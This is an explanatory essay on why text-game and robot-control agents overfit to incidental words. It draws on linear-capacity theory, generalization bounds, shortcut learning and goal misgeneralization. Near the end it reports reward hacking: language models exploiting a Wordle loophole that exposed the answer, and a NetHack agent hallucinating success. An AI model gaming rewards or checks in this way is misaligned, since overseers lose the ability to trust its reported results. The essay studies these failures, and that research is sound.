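In Coin Collector, exploring the same games more thoroughly cannot break a room lookup and may even strengthen it. Suppose the agent passes through room A, turns around by mistake and re-enters it by going west. The best command is still "go east", because the coin lies that way. The agent can choose this command by relying on the room's words, but not by following the rule against reversing its last move.

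Suppose the two-room model also has a record in which the agent returns to room A by going west, with target +1, and one in which it returns to room B by going east, with target −1. Each last command now occurs once with each target, so its weight ends at zero. The incidental words alone then determine the prediction, with weights of ±1/k. If a new game reuses room A's description and the agent enters by going west, the sum is now +1, and a single incidental word is enough to cause the error. An agent with memory can avoid this error because it can detect that it has turned around. That might help explain why the LSTM-DRQN usually did better than the LSTM-DQN with few games.

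Random commands make replayed routes less useful. Chaudhury and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues, stopped lowering the share of random commands at 0.2. At that rate, only about 3.5% of 15-command stretches contain no random command (0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.035). A random command usually puts the agent in the wrong room or leaves it where it was, so a fixed series of commands no longer fits. To win regularly in training, the agent has to use the current text to find its place again. Pure route replay is therefore an unlikely explanation for these text-game results, though an agent could still combine knowledge of the game with a room lookup.

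### Limits of the linear example

The two-room model ignores word order and adds up each word's separate contribution. The agents in the experiments read words in sequence through an LSTM, so they can respond to a combination, such as a room name together with a particular exit. They can represent rules that the two-room model cannot, including better rules and more specific room lookups.

The model also starts from zero weights, whereas Yuan and colleagues' agents started from random word vectors. A word that never occurs in training keeps its random vector and can still affect the agent's choice, so the conclusion that unfamiliar words are harmless probably does not apply to these agents.

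A real network might rely on incidental words more or less than the model does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compares linear and nonlinear networks on data with two equally predictive features, one of which is easier to pick up. Both kinds of network relied more on the easier feature, and the nonlinear ones did so more strongly. A network could rely more on the easier feature even when it was less predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a shortcut becomes easier to pick up the more closely it correlates with the correct label. Within a single text game, a room's name correlates perfectly with the right direction. However, Song and colleagues found that making their networks wider or deeper often reduced the generalization gap, even though larger networks can memorize more. They did not test Q-learning and left open whether it would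 benefit too.

The targets also differ, because the model fits two fixed numbers, whereas a Q-learning agent's targets change as its estimates change. Training may also stop long before the agent fits its targets exactly. The threshold of two incidental words is therefore specific to the model. In an LSTM, the threshold could be higher or lower and could differ from word to word.

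## Why does the number of training games matter so much?

In the two-room example, each incidental word occurred in only one room, so it predicted the right direction perfectly. In a larger set of games, the same word is likely to appear in rooms that require different directions. After about ten games, few common words still predict the direction perfectly on their own. But an agent can still use rare words and combinations of words to memorize hundreds of rooms. More games help mainly because they make learning the general rule easier than memorizing the answers.

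### Words that match the right direction by chance

Suppose each game contains one choice, between east and west, and each direction is equally likely to be right. Each of V incidental words occurs in a game with probability one half, regardless of which direction is right. A word is a perfect predictor if it occurs in every game where one direction is right and in no game where the other is right.

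In a single game, the first pattern holds with probability one half. Over N games it holds with probability 2^(−N), and so does the reverse pattern. The chance for one word is therefore 2^(1−N), and the expected number of perfect predictors is

V · 2^(1−N)

With 1,000 words, this gives 62.5 perfect predictors after 5 games, about 2 after 10, and 0.002 after 20. Each extra game halves the number, so 21 games bring it below 1 even with a vocabulary of a million words. N is the number of distinct games, so replaying a game does not reduce the number of perfect predictors.

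Perfect coincidences involving single common words can't be the main cause of overfitting. Training on 20 games should be enough to remove them, yet the best agent that Chaudhury and colleagues trained on 25 easy games won only about a third of new games.

An agent can also use words in combination. For example, it might go east if exactly one of "study" and "unguarded" occurs. Two words can be present or absent in four ways, so there are 16 possible rules for choosing between east and west. Ten of these rules depend on both words. A vocabulary of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and each rule fits N random directions with probability 2^(−N). The same calculation works for three words, where each trio has 218 rules that depend on all three.

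| Training games | One-word rules that fit by chance | Two-word rules | Three-word rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | 156,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4,900 | 35 million |
| 20 | 0.002 | 4.8 | 35,000 |
| 25 | 0.00006 | 0.15 | 1,100 |
| 40 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.03 |

An LSTM can respond to such combinations, so it may need more games than a model that treats each word separately, but 40 games would still rule out nearly all of these rules. A real game also contains about 15 choices instead of one, so a short rule is even less likely to fit them all by chance.

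The agent can also rely on different words in different rooms, and rare words are useful for this. If a word occurs in k training rooms, the chance that all of them require the same direction is 2^(1−k). This is 1 for a word that occurs in one room, 1/2 for two rooms, and 1/4 for three. A word found in 1% of rooms occurs about four times in 25 games of 15 rooms, so it has a 1/8 chance of always going with the same direction. In 500 games it occurs about 75 times, and the chance is practically zero.

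### How many rooms can a linear rule memorize?

The two-room model gave each word a weight and chose a direction from the sum. With enough words, this linear rule can memorize far more than two rooms. Each room is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each word or other feature. There are 2^N ways to assign east or west to N rooms, and how much the rule can memorize depends on how many of these assignments some set of weights can reproduce.

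Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the answer for points in general position, which means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number is

C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

The proof adds one point at a time. Each assignment that a linear rule can reproduce for the first N points remains reproducible with at least one direction for the new point. Both directions work if some boundary between east and west passes through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through a point removes one dimension, so both directions work for C(N, d−1) assignments. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). With two features, for example, a linear rule can reproduce 6 of the 8 assignments for three rooms and 8 of the 16 for four rooms.

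When the number of points N is no larger than the number of features d, the formula gives 2^N, so a linear rule can reproduce every assignment of labels. Twenty-five games of 15 rooms give about 375 points. If the descriptions supply at least 375 features and the points are in general position, the points are linearly independent. A weighted sum of the features can then match any list of numbers, including Q-values. With one such sum for each of the four directions, the agent can match any set of directions, even random ones.

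Cover also found that a linear rule has a capacity of two points per weight. At N = 2d it can reproduce exactly half of all assignments, and for large d that fraction falls sharply as N passes 2d. With 1,000 features in general position, the rule can reproduce nearly every assignment for 1,800 rooms but only about one in 100,000 for 2,200 rooms. Its capacity of 2,000 rooms corresponds to about 133 games.

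Text does not fully meet the condition of general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) note that the condition usually fails for data with a simple underlying structure, and prove that a linear rule can then reproduce fewer assignments. TextWorld's templates create such structure. Suppose a description consists of one of two room names and one of two filler phrases, which gives four possible rooms and four features. Pair the room that has the first name and first filler with the room that has the second name and second filler. The features of these two rooms add up to the same total as those of the other two. A linear rule therefore cannot assign east to both rooms in one pair and west to both in the other, or the reverse, so it can reproduce only 14 of the 16 possible assignments.

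Vocabulary size can overstate how much a linear rule can memorize. If every description used the same 30 words in different proportions, the capacity would be about 60 rooms, however many words the vocabulary contained. House-style descriptions vary more than that, so their capacity should lie between 60 rooms and the number the full vocabulary would suggest.

A network can also combine words into new features, which lets it memorize more. Cover similarly added products of the original features, and 1,000 words give 499,500 products of two different words. These extra features are why networks can memorize 500 games, which contain at least 7,500 rooms. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain why an agent fails to memorize a larger training set.

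#### Rules that agree in training and disagree on a new room

When several rules fit all the training rooms, they may give different answers for a new one. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one fitting rule puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. By the argument used in the proof, the share of assignments that leave a new room ambiguous is

C(N, d−1) / C(N, d)

With 1,000 features and 375 training rooms, this share is 1, so the training games never determine the answer for a new room. The share is still about 0.96 with 2,000 rooms and falls to about 0.15 with 7,500. An agent may therefore need several times as many training rooms as features before the training data alone determine most of its answers.

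This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every assignment that a linear rule can reproduce as equally likely. Cover leaves out that similar points often belong to the same class and that the training method is more likely to produce some fitting rules than others, both of which could help a real learner.

### When the general rule becomes the cheaper fit

Adding rooms to the two-room model shows how this preference changes. Suppose there are n training rooms where the last command was "go east" and the agent should continue east, and n where it was "go west" and the agent should continue west. Each room has k incidental words that occur in no other room. As before, the target is +1 for east and −1 for west, and all weights start at zero.

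An incidental word's weight changes only when the agent trains on the one room that contains it. The weight of the last command, "go east", changes in all n rooms that contain it, so it grows n times as fast. When the sums match the targets, each incidental word has a weight of magnitude 1/(n + k), and "go east" has a weight of n/(n + k).

Now suppose the agent meets one of the eastward rooms in a new game but enters it by going west, so that west is right. The sum is

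s = (k − n)/(k + n)

With one room per direction, this is the formula for the original two-room example. The wrong direction now scores higher only if the description has more incidental words than there are training rooms for each direction.

| Rooms per direction (n) | Weight of the last command | Sum in the new game, with k = 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | East (wrong) |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | East (wrong) |
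| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | Tie |
| 50 | 0.83 | −0.67 | West (right) |
| 100 | 0.91 | −0.82 | West (right) |

The change happens because gradient descent from zero ends at the rule that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the general rule, that sum is 2 however many rooms there are. A pure room lookup needs k weights of size 1/k in each of 2n rooms, so its sum is 2n/k. With ten incidental words per room, the lookup has the smaller sum below ten rooms per direction, and the general rule has the smaller sum above ten. Gradient descent finds a mixture of the two with a smaller sum than either, and the general rule's share of the mixture increases with every room.

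In real games, incidental words also recur. Suppose "study" appears in *a* rooms where east is correct and *b* rooms where west is correct. The first training step changes the word's weight in proportion to *a* − *b*, because the two kinds of room push it in opposite directions. If the name has no connection with the route, the size of this difference is typically about the square root of *a* + *b*. The weight of "go east" changes in proportion to the number of rooms that contain it, because they all push it the same way. With 20 times as many games, the first step therefore changes the weight of "go east" 20 times as much, but the weight of a typical room name only about 4.5 times as much.

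The linear model underestimates overfitting on small training sets. Twenty-five easy games contain roughly 90 rooms for each of the four last commands, which should be enough to outweigh dozens of incidental words, but Chaudhury and colleagues' agents did much worse than this suggests. One likely reason is that an LSTM can combine words into a strong signal for a particular room, while the linear model must spread the signal across individual words. The agents also had to combine the last command with the available exits and estimate the distance to the coin. More games favor the general rule but do not guarantee that training will find it.

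### Features that stay the same and features that vary

Song and colleagues give a general description of this problem. An environment has an underlying state s, and a parameter θ identifies the level. What the agent observes is

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f produces features that have the same meaning in every level, while g_θ produces features that vary with the level and don't help in new ones. h combines the two into one observation. In a text game, f would supply the exits, g_θ would supply the room names and filler, and h would be the template that joins them into a paragraph. Observational overfitting means relying on features from g_θ, which are irrelevant to how the environment works.

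To isolate this kind of overfitting, Song and colleagues keep the state, the rewards and the effects of actions identical in all levels and change only g_θ, which produces the features that vary. An agent that does worse in a new level must have been misled by those features. Coin Collector is a less clean test because the map changes along with the wording, so an agent could also fail there because it memorized a route.

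They also tested how much a network could memorize when it received only the varying features, which left it no general rule to learn. In one control task with artificial images, a network with about 600,000 parameters could memorize 30 levels but not 50. Another with 622,000 parameters could memorize 2 levels but not 5, and a third with 823,000 could not memorize even 2. A network can therefore memorize far less in training than its parameter count suggests, and the amount depends heavily on its design. The text-game networks had not reached a memorization limit at 500 games.

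#### A gap that gradient descent cannot avoid

Song and colleagues also calculated the exact expected cost in a new level of their one-step control problem. The state s is a list of n random numbers, and the agent responds with another list of n numbers, a. The cost is half the squared length of s + a, so the best action is −s, which makes the cost zero.

The agent receives two scrambled copies of the state. One contains n numbers and is scrambled the same way in every level. The other contains p numbers, where p is much larger than n, and is scrambled differently in each level. The agent can rely on either copy in training, but only on the first in a new level.

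The agent is linear and trains on m levels by gradient descent, with initial weights drawn at random with standard deviation ψ. It reaches zero cost in training. Its expected cost in a new level is the sum of two parts, E₁ and E₂. After simplification, the first is

E₁ = n(1 + nm/p) / (2(m + 1)²)

This part would remain even if all weights started at zero. In a training level, a share m/(m + 1) of the action then comes from the constant features, and 1/(m + 1) comes from that level's own features. These are the same shares as in the room model above with k = 1. In a new level, the 1/(m + 1) share is missing, and the varying features add some noise.

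The second part is

E₂ = (ψ²n²/2) · [ (m + 2)/(m + 1) − (m²/(m + 1)) · (n/p) ]

Overfitting comes from initial weights that training never corrects. The weights could move in n + p directions, but gradient descent changes them only in the directions that the training observations cover. Each level covers n directions, so m levels cover only nm, and adding levels lets training correct the weights in more directions.

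With n = 10, p = 1,000 and ψ = 1, the formulas give these costs:

| Training levels (m) | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

An agent that always outputs zeros has an expected cost of 5. After perfect training on ten levels, the learning agent's cost in a new level is ten times as high. Almost all of this cost comes from the random initial weights. If they were a tenth as large, E₂ would be a hundredth of the values in the table.

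The result assumes that the agent is linear, uses exact gradients and acts only once. It also assumes that there are at most p/n levels and that the varying features of each level are at right angles to those of every other level. In a text game, this last condition would mean that no incidental word occurred in two games. In real games, these words do recur, which can mislead the agent in a new game but also produces the conflicts that reduce their weights. The formulas show that a gap is unavoidable in one simple case, but they don't give its size for an LSTM that plays Coin Collector.

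#### Whether to count games or rooms

In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) disagree with part of this framework. They argue that levels of a game need not be treated as separate environments, because they all belong to a single decision process and each level only shows the agent a different part of it. In their view, observational overfitting is a failure to generalize to new states, much as in supervised learning.

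On this view, 25 Coin Collector games provide about 375 examples instead of 25. This seems right for room names, because the generator chooses a name for each room. For words that stay the same throughout a game, the number of games is the better count. In Chaudhury and colleagues' games, for example, a word in the goal statement accompanied all 15 rooms, so only another game with that word in its goal can independently test the word's link with a route.

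### Bounds on the generalization gap

None of these models covers a full game with many steps. General bounds do, though they are much less precise. Song and colleagues cite one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ when an agent trains on m randomly chosen levels:

gap ≤ Rad_m + O(√(log(1/δ)/m))

Rad_m, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the available policies could fit random noise. Calculating it involves marking each level +1 or −1 at random, finding the policy whose rewards best match the marks, and averaging that match over many random markings. In Song and colleagues' framework, if no available policy responds to the varying features, each policy earns the same reward in every level and the complexity is zero. The second term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of levels, so going from 25 to 500 levels divides it by about 4.5.

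Bertran and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how much the agent retains about its training levels. They treat a level as an instance, in which the same commands always produce the same results, as they do in a Coin Collector game. If the possible values of a policy span a range of C, then

E|V_train − V_new| ≤ √( (2C²/m) · I(levels; policy) )

V_train is the policy's average value on the m training levels, and V_new is its expected value on levels from the same source. I(levels; policy) is the mutual information between the training levels and the finished policy. It measures how much someone could learn about the training levels by inspecting the policy.

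In Coin Collector, C is 1 if the only reward is 1 for the coin. If the policy contains one nat of information in total (about 1.4 bits), the bound is 0.28 for 25 games and 0.06 for 500. But an agent that memorizes usually retains more information as it trains on more games. If it stores one random left-or-right turn from each game, the information grows in proportion to m, and the bound stays at √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18 for any number of games. This bound is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

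More games therefore tighten the bound only if the agent retains less about each one. If training led to the anticlockwise rule whichever games the agent played, the policy would contain no information about those games and the expected gap would be zero. An agent could also store details of its training games and still use a general rule in new ones, so the bound does not prove that a policy containing a lot of information about its training games must fail.

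### Acting when the training games leave the answer open

Ghosh and colleagues explain why uncertainty about new environments is harder to handle in reinforcement learning than in ordinary classification. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training environments. The expected test score of a policy π is

J_test(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

Here M is one possible version of the environment, and J_M(π) is policy π's score in that version. The average is over all versions consistent with the training data, weighted by how probable each is. The equation holds if the probabilities assigned before training were correct. With few training games, many versions remain possible, and the best policy has to do reasonably well across them.

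They illustrate this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which finds them 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map is the better choice only if the robot can read more than 95% of such maps correctly. Learning to do that may take many training zoos. In Coin Collector, a room lookup is like reading the map, and trying the exits in rotation is like looking through the windows.

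Ghosh and colleagues then turned image classification into a game in which the agent could keep guessing until it named the right label. When a Q-learning agent guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated the same guess at every step. A version that instead tried its next most likely label performed equally well in training and better on new images. They also trained a standard policy-gradient agent on 50 levels of a maze game. Its test score fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random agent.

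A text-game agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose an agent remembers only its last command, and it wrongly goes north from the study, back to the cookhouse. The only exit there leads south, so it returns to the study, where it sees the same description and remembers the same last command as before. If it always gives the same response to the same input, it will go north again and keep moving between the two rooms until it runs out of steps.

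Because one such error can lose the game, small changes in accuracy have a large effect on the score. Chaudhury and colleagues' best score after training on 25 easy games corresponds to a fatal error in about 7% of rooms, and their best score after 500 games corresponds to 0.9%. Training on twenty times as many games thus reduced the error rate about eightfold, though the exact factor is uncertain because there were only 20 test games.

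## Is this shortcut learning, and what is different about agents?

Researchers often call failures like these shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes swap places, because it learned to use position instead of shape.

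They classify the rules that a network can learn by the tests each rule passes:

| Rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended rule | Passes | Passes | Passes |

By this scheme, an agent that wins its 25 training games but loses most new games from the same generator is overfitting, because an agent that had learned a shortcut would have won the new games too. Song and colleagues' term "observational overfitting" fits this classification.

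The answer changes if we treat the 25 games themselves as the source of the data. Every training episode takes place in one of them, so another episode in the same games is new data from the same source, and the agent wins it. An unseen game is then a changed condition, and going west at the word "study" is a shortcut. Both readings describe the same behaviour, but treating the generator as the source is more useful for choosing a remedy, because it separates the associations that more games from the generator will remove from those that will remain.

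### Coincidences and built-in correlations

TextWorld assigns room names and filler at random, so any link between "study" and "go west" is a coincidence of the games in the training set. Other correlations are part of the process that produces the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model them as selective rejection. Suppose a phrase has no connection with the right direction, but someone checks the finished rooms and discards a share r of those where the phrase appears and west is right. Out of 100 rooms with the phrase, 50 lead east and 50(1 − r) of the others survive. The share of the remaining rooms where east is right is therefore

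P(east | phrase) = 1/(2 − r)

If r is one half, this share is two thirds, no matter how many rooms the generator produces. The effect of coincidence shrinks with more rooms. If n rooms contain the phrase, chance typically moves the share away from 50% by 50/√n percentage points. The table compares the two effects for a phrase that occurs in 1% of rooms, in games of 15 rooms.

| Training games | Rooms with the phrase | Typical deviation by chance | Built-in deviation (r = 0.5) |
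|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 4 | 25 points | 17 points |
| 500 | 75 | 6 points | 17 points |
| 50,000 | 7,500 | 0.6 points | 17 points |

With 25 training games, it is hard to tell a correlation built into the game generator from one that arose by chance. With 50,000, only the built-in correlation is left, and an agent that uses it will score better on new games from the same generator.

Even slight correlations of this kind affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave a trained model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it in the data with the 50 least tied to it. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words, which included common words such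 as "for" and "there". The difference was only 2 points with a different model and a dataset about a hundredth of the size. Single words are unnatural inputs, so these figures may not show how the models treat the same words in a sentence.

The same thing happens with agents in the platform game CoinRun. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these varied levels and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels. Its agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and did not seek the coin out.

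A little variation in the coin's position helped far more than a large number of levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. The amount of variation an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze where the goal was always near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner until the goal was placed within quite a large region during training.

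Chaudhury and colleagues' Coin Collector training games are also all alike in one way, which is that each is 15 rooms long, so tests on longer games can reveal a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. If the agent trained on 50 easy games made errors at a constant rate, it should have won about 37% of 20-room games and 28% of 25-room games. It won less than half as many, which is some evidence that it relied partly on the usual length, though the test sets were too small to be sure. The agent trained on 500 games won slightly more than expected from a constant error rate, so it shows no sign of this shortcut.

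### Should a single word ever determine an action?

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They define a competency problem as one where no single feature predicts the label. With two labels, this means

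P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

and all the information is in how the words combine.

Actions do not satisfy this condition. One example is a room in the middle of an easy Coin Collector game, if the route turns at random.

| What the agent has read | Chance that "go west" is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| The room name "study" | 25% |
| The last command "go south" | 33% |
| An exit to the "west" | 50% |
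| An exit to the "west" and the last command "go south" | 100% |

The strongest evidence does come from a combination, as Gardner and colleagues would expect. But the exit word doubles the chance by itself, and this isn't misleading, because an agent can only go west if there is an exit to the west. A single word in the description can even determine the action, as "coin" does in the last room, because descriptions report facts about the world and one fact can be enough.

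Their argument still applies to the narrower question of whether an agent understands what it reads. An agent that issues "take coin" whenever a description contains "coin" will be right in every game the generator produces, but it would be wrong if a description said someone had already taken the coin. Gardner and colleagues make the same distinction for reviews. Relying on the word "amazing" is useful for a system that only has to classify real reviews accurately, but it is no evidence that the system understands them.

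Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can predict a label without affecting it, and vice versa. For example, if reviewers mostly praise pizza and complain about sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in a sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged.

An example of the second case would be a text game that describes an east door as "locked", "not locked", "open" or "not open", each equally often. The player should go east if the door is "open" or "not locked". None of the words "locked", "open" and "not" predicts the right command by itself, since half the doors described with each word are passable. But swapping "locked" and "open", or adding or removing "not", reverses the right command.

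A word is incidental if replacing it, with everything else unchanged, never changes the right action. Researchers cannot tell whether a word is incidental from word counts alone, and Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious requires knowledge of the task. In text games, the generator's rules are known, so a researcher can work out the right action after any change to the text.

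Relevant words can also mislead an agent. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no effect on the label from features that affect the label but do not determine it on their own. The exit word "west" is the second kind. An agent that goes west whenever it reads "west" will be wrong half the time, but deleting the word would make its task harder. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a similar dilemma in balancing data, where too little balancing leaves spurious correlations and too much discards meaningful information.

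### Causal confusion, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

Three other failures can look like a spurious token association, but they have different causes.

Causal confusion affects agents that learn by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the network learns to drive well.

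In an equivalent example from a text game, an expert might run from a troll for several turns, while the game prints "you are out of breath" after each turn of running. An agent that copies the expert can learn to run when it reads this phrase. It will predict most of the expert's commands correctly, but it will never start running when it plays by itself. The expert's earlier commands cause the phrase to appear, so it accompanies running in every game, and more recordings will not reveal the mistake. In one driving study that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not, but had nearly twice as many collisions when it drove.

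Rewards can correct this error, because an agent that never starts running loses to the troll. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment to find the one that earned the most reward. In Coin Collector, the same search on the training games would not rule out looking up the direction by room, because going west from the study earns the full reward in those games.

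In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. If a tester moved the coin in Coin Collector from the last room to the middle of the chain, an agent that had learned to head for the end might navigate every room correctly and walk past the coin. An agent trained on 25 games usually fails earlier by taking a wrong exit, which Langosco and colleagues would call a capability failure. They expect goal misgeneralization only when training is varied enough to teach robust skills, because agents trained with less variety tend to memorize action sequences. The risk is therefore greater when an agent trains on many games that share a built-in correlation than when it trains on few games.

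*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reward hacking as getting more reward than the designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The discovery bonus that Yuan and colleagues gave for new observations could create such a loophole. If a game changed its filler text on each visit to a room, the agent could keep collecting the bonus by walking back and forth between two rooms.

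Language models also do this in practice. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a loophole that exposed the hidden solution. Three of the models exploited it, often after several ordinary games, and once a model had used the loophole, it almost always did so again. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent in NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters, took a drug and hallucinated that it had reached its goal, which counted as success.

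Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as shortcut learning in reinforcement learning, and mention an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. A better reward function would stop the algorithm from pausing the game, but Coin Collector needs a different remedy, because its reward is already correct and the agent can still learn to go west at the word "study".

### Agents that ignore their instructions

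An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore words that matter. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested one called π0.5 in a simulated task where the robot must put a named fruit on a plate. They left the scene unchanged but replaced the fruit in the instruction with another one on the table, for example "pear" with "peach". The robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes.

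They then kept the instruction and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The robot grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes. It seems to have learned where to reach in a familiar scene, without using the fruit's name or appearance to choose its target. This was one task with few episodes, and a policy that follows the changed instruction about a quarter of the time could still fail ten times out of ten. But *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found the same tendency in several models, which often carried out the task they were trained on in that scene even when the instruction was empty.

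The training data make this possible. A human operator typically demonstrates one task many times in one scene, so the scene reveals the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as a bound:

I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

Here a is the action, l is the instruction and v is the scene. H(l | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction for someone who knows the scene, and H(l | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the action. The difference, I(a; l | v), measures how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other when the scene is known. Since uncertainty cannot be negative, the difference cannot exceed H(l | v).

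If each scene has a single instruction, H(l | v) is zero, and the instruction adds nothing to what the scene implies about the action. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations and another for 5%, the limit is 0.29 bits.

The bound applies to the data and does not prove that a policy will ignore its instructions. When the bound is zero, a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the demonstrations as well as one that follows it. Lian and colleagues say that this prevents the model from learning to depend on language. That claim is too strong, because a model may retain some language understanding from before robot training. A high value of H(l | v) does not guarantee that a policy will use its instructions either. Adding "fetch the bowl" alongside "get the bowl" raises the uncertainty about the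 instruction, but the right action is the same for both.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions to see how much it could achieve from the scene alone. These are its success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, next to those of a policy that received instructions.

| LIBERO test set | Tasks per scene | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
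| Spatial | 1 | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 1 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 1 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 10 | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, a high score is almost no evidence that a policy follows instructions. In the Goal set, the policy given no instructions succeeds about one time in ten, the same rate as guessing among the ten tasks.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, describe another imbalance in the data, which vary much more in images than in language. A recording with hundreds of frames supplies hundreds of pairs of images and actions but only one instruction.

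#### Instructions that select a memorized movement

In some of these failures, the instruction still affects what the agent does. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 381 tests of π0.5 on LIBERO with changed instructions and scenes. The robot repeated the original task's movement in 52% of the tests and carried out a different training task in 15%. Its movement lost all structure in only 4%. When a changed instruction triggers a different training task, the words select a memorized movement instead of specifying a new one.

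The robot also used its camera to adjust its reach when Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres. In nine tests, they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the robot tracked whichever object was now in the original target's place instead of following the target to its new position.

Chen and colleagues found that more demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem. Whether they used a quarter of the original data or all of it, success on swapped objects and changed tasks was at least 34 percentage points lower than on the familiar ones. They then added scenes where the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on each original demonstration together with its counterpart. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in both cases, success at new positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in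 40.

The image must also show which movement the scene requires. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The success rate on the familiar tasks then fell from 94% to 24%.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Most of these policies learned by imitation, although *VLA Grounder* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a central tool for improving them afterwards. *CounterAlign* (2026) attributes part of the problem to imitation, because the policy receives the instruction as an input but the training loss does not measure whether the movement matches it. The paper adds a learned reward that measures this match.

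Rewarding an agent for completing the instructed task encourages it to read the instruction only if the same scene appears with different instructions. Suppose k tasks are equally common in a scene and the agent can complete one per episode. A policy that ignores the instruction can then succeed in at most 1/k of the episodes. With one task per scene, it can succeed in every episode, so reading the instruction earns no extra reward.

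Training on a small set of cooking games is close to the one-task case. Each game has one house and one recipe, so in a set of 20 games the description of the house will usually identify the recipe. The bound applies if we treat the recipe as the instruction and the house as the scene. An agent could learn what to cook in each kitchen without using the cookbook, and replaying the same 20 games would never penalize it for this.

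*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) reports a failure of this kind in reinforcement-learning agents. In the paper's game, Messenger, a manual states which figure on a grid is an enemy, which carries a message and which is the goal. A figure's role can change between games. Training used 44 games, and the test games gave the message and goal roles only to figures that had never had those roles in training. In the easiest stage, the agent only had to reach the right one of three nearby figures.

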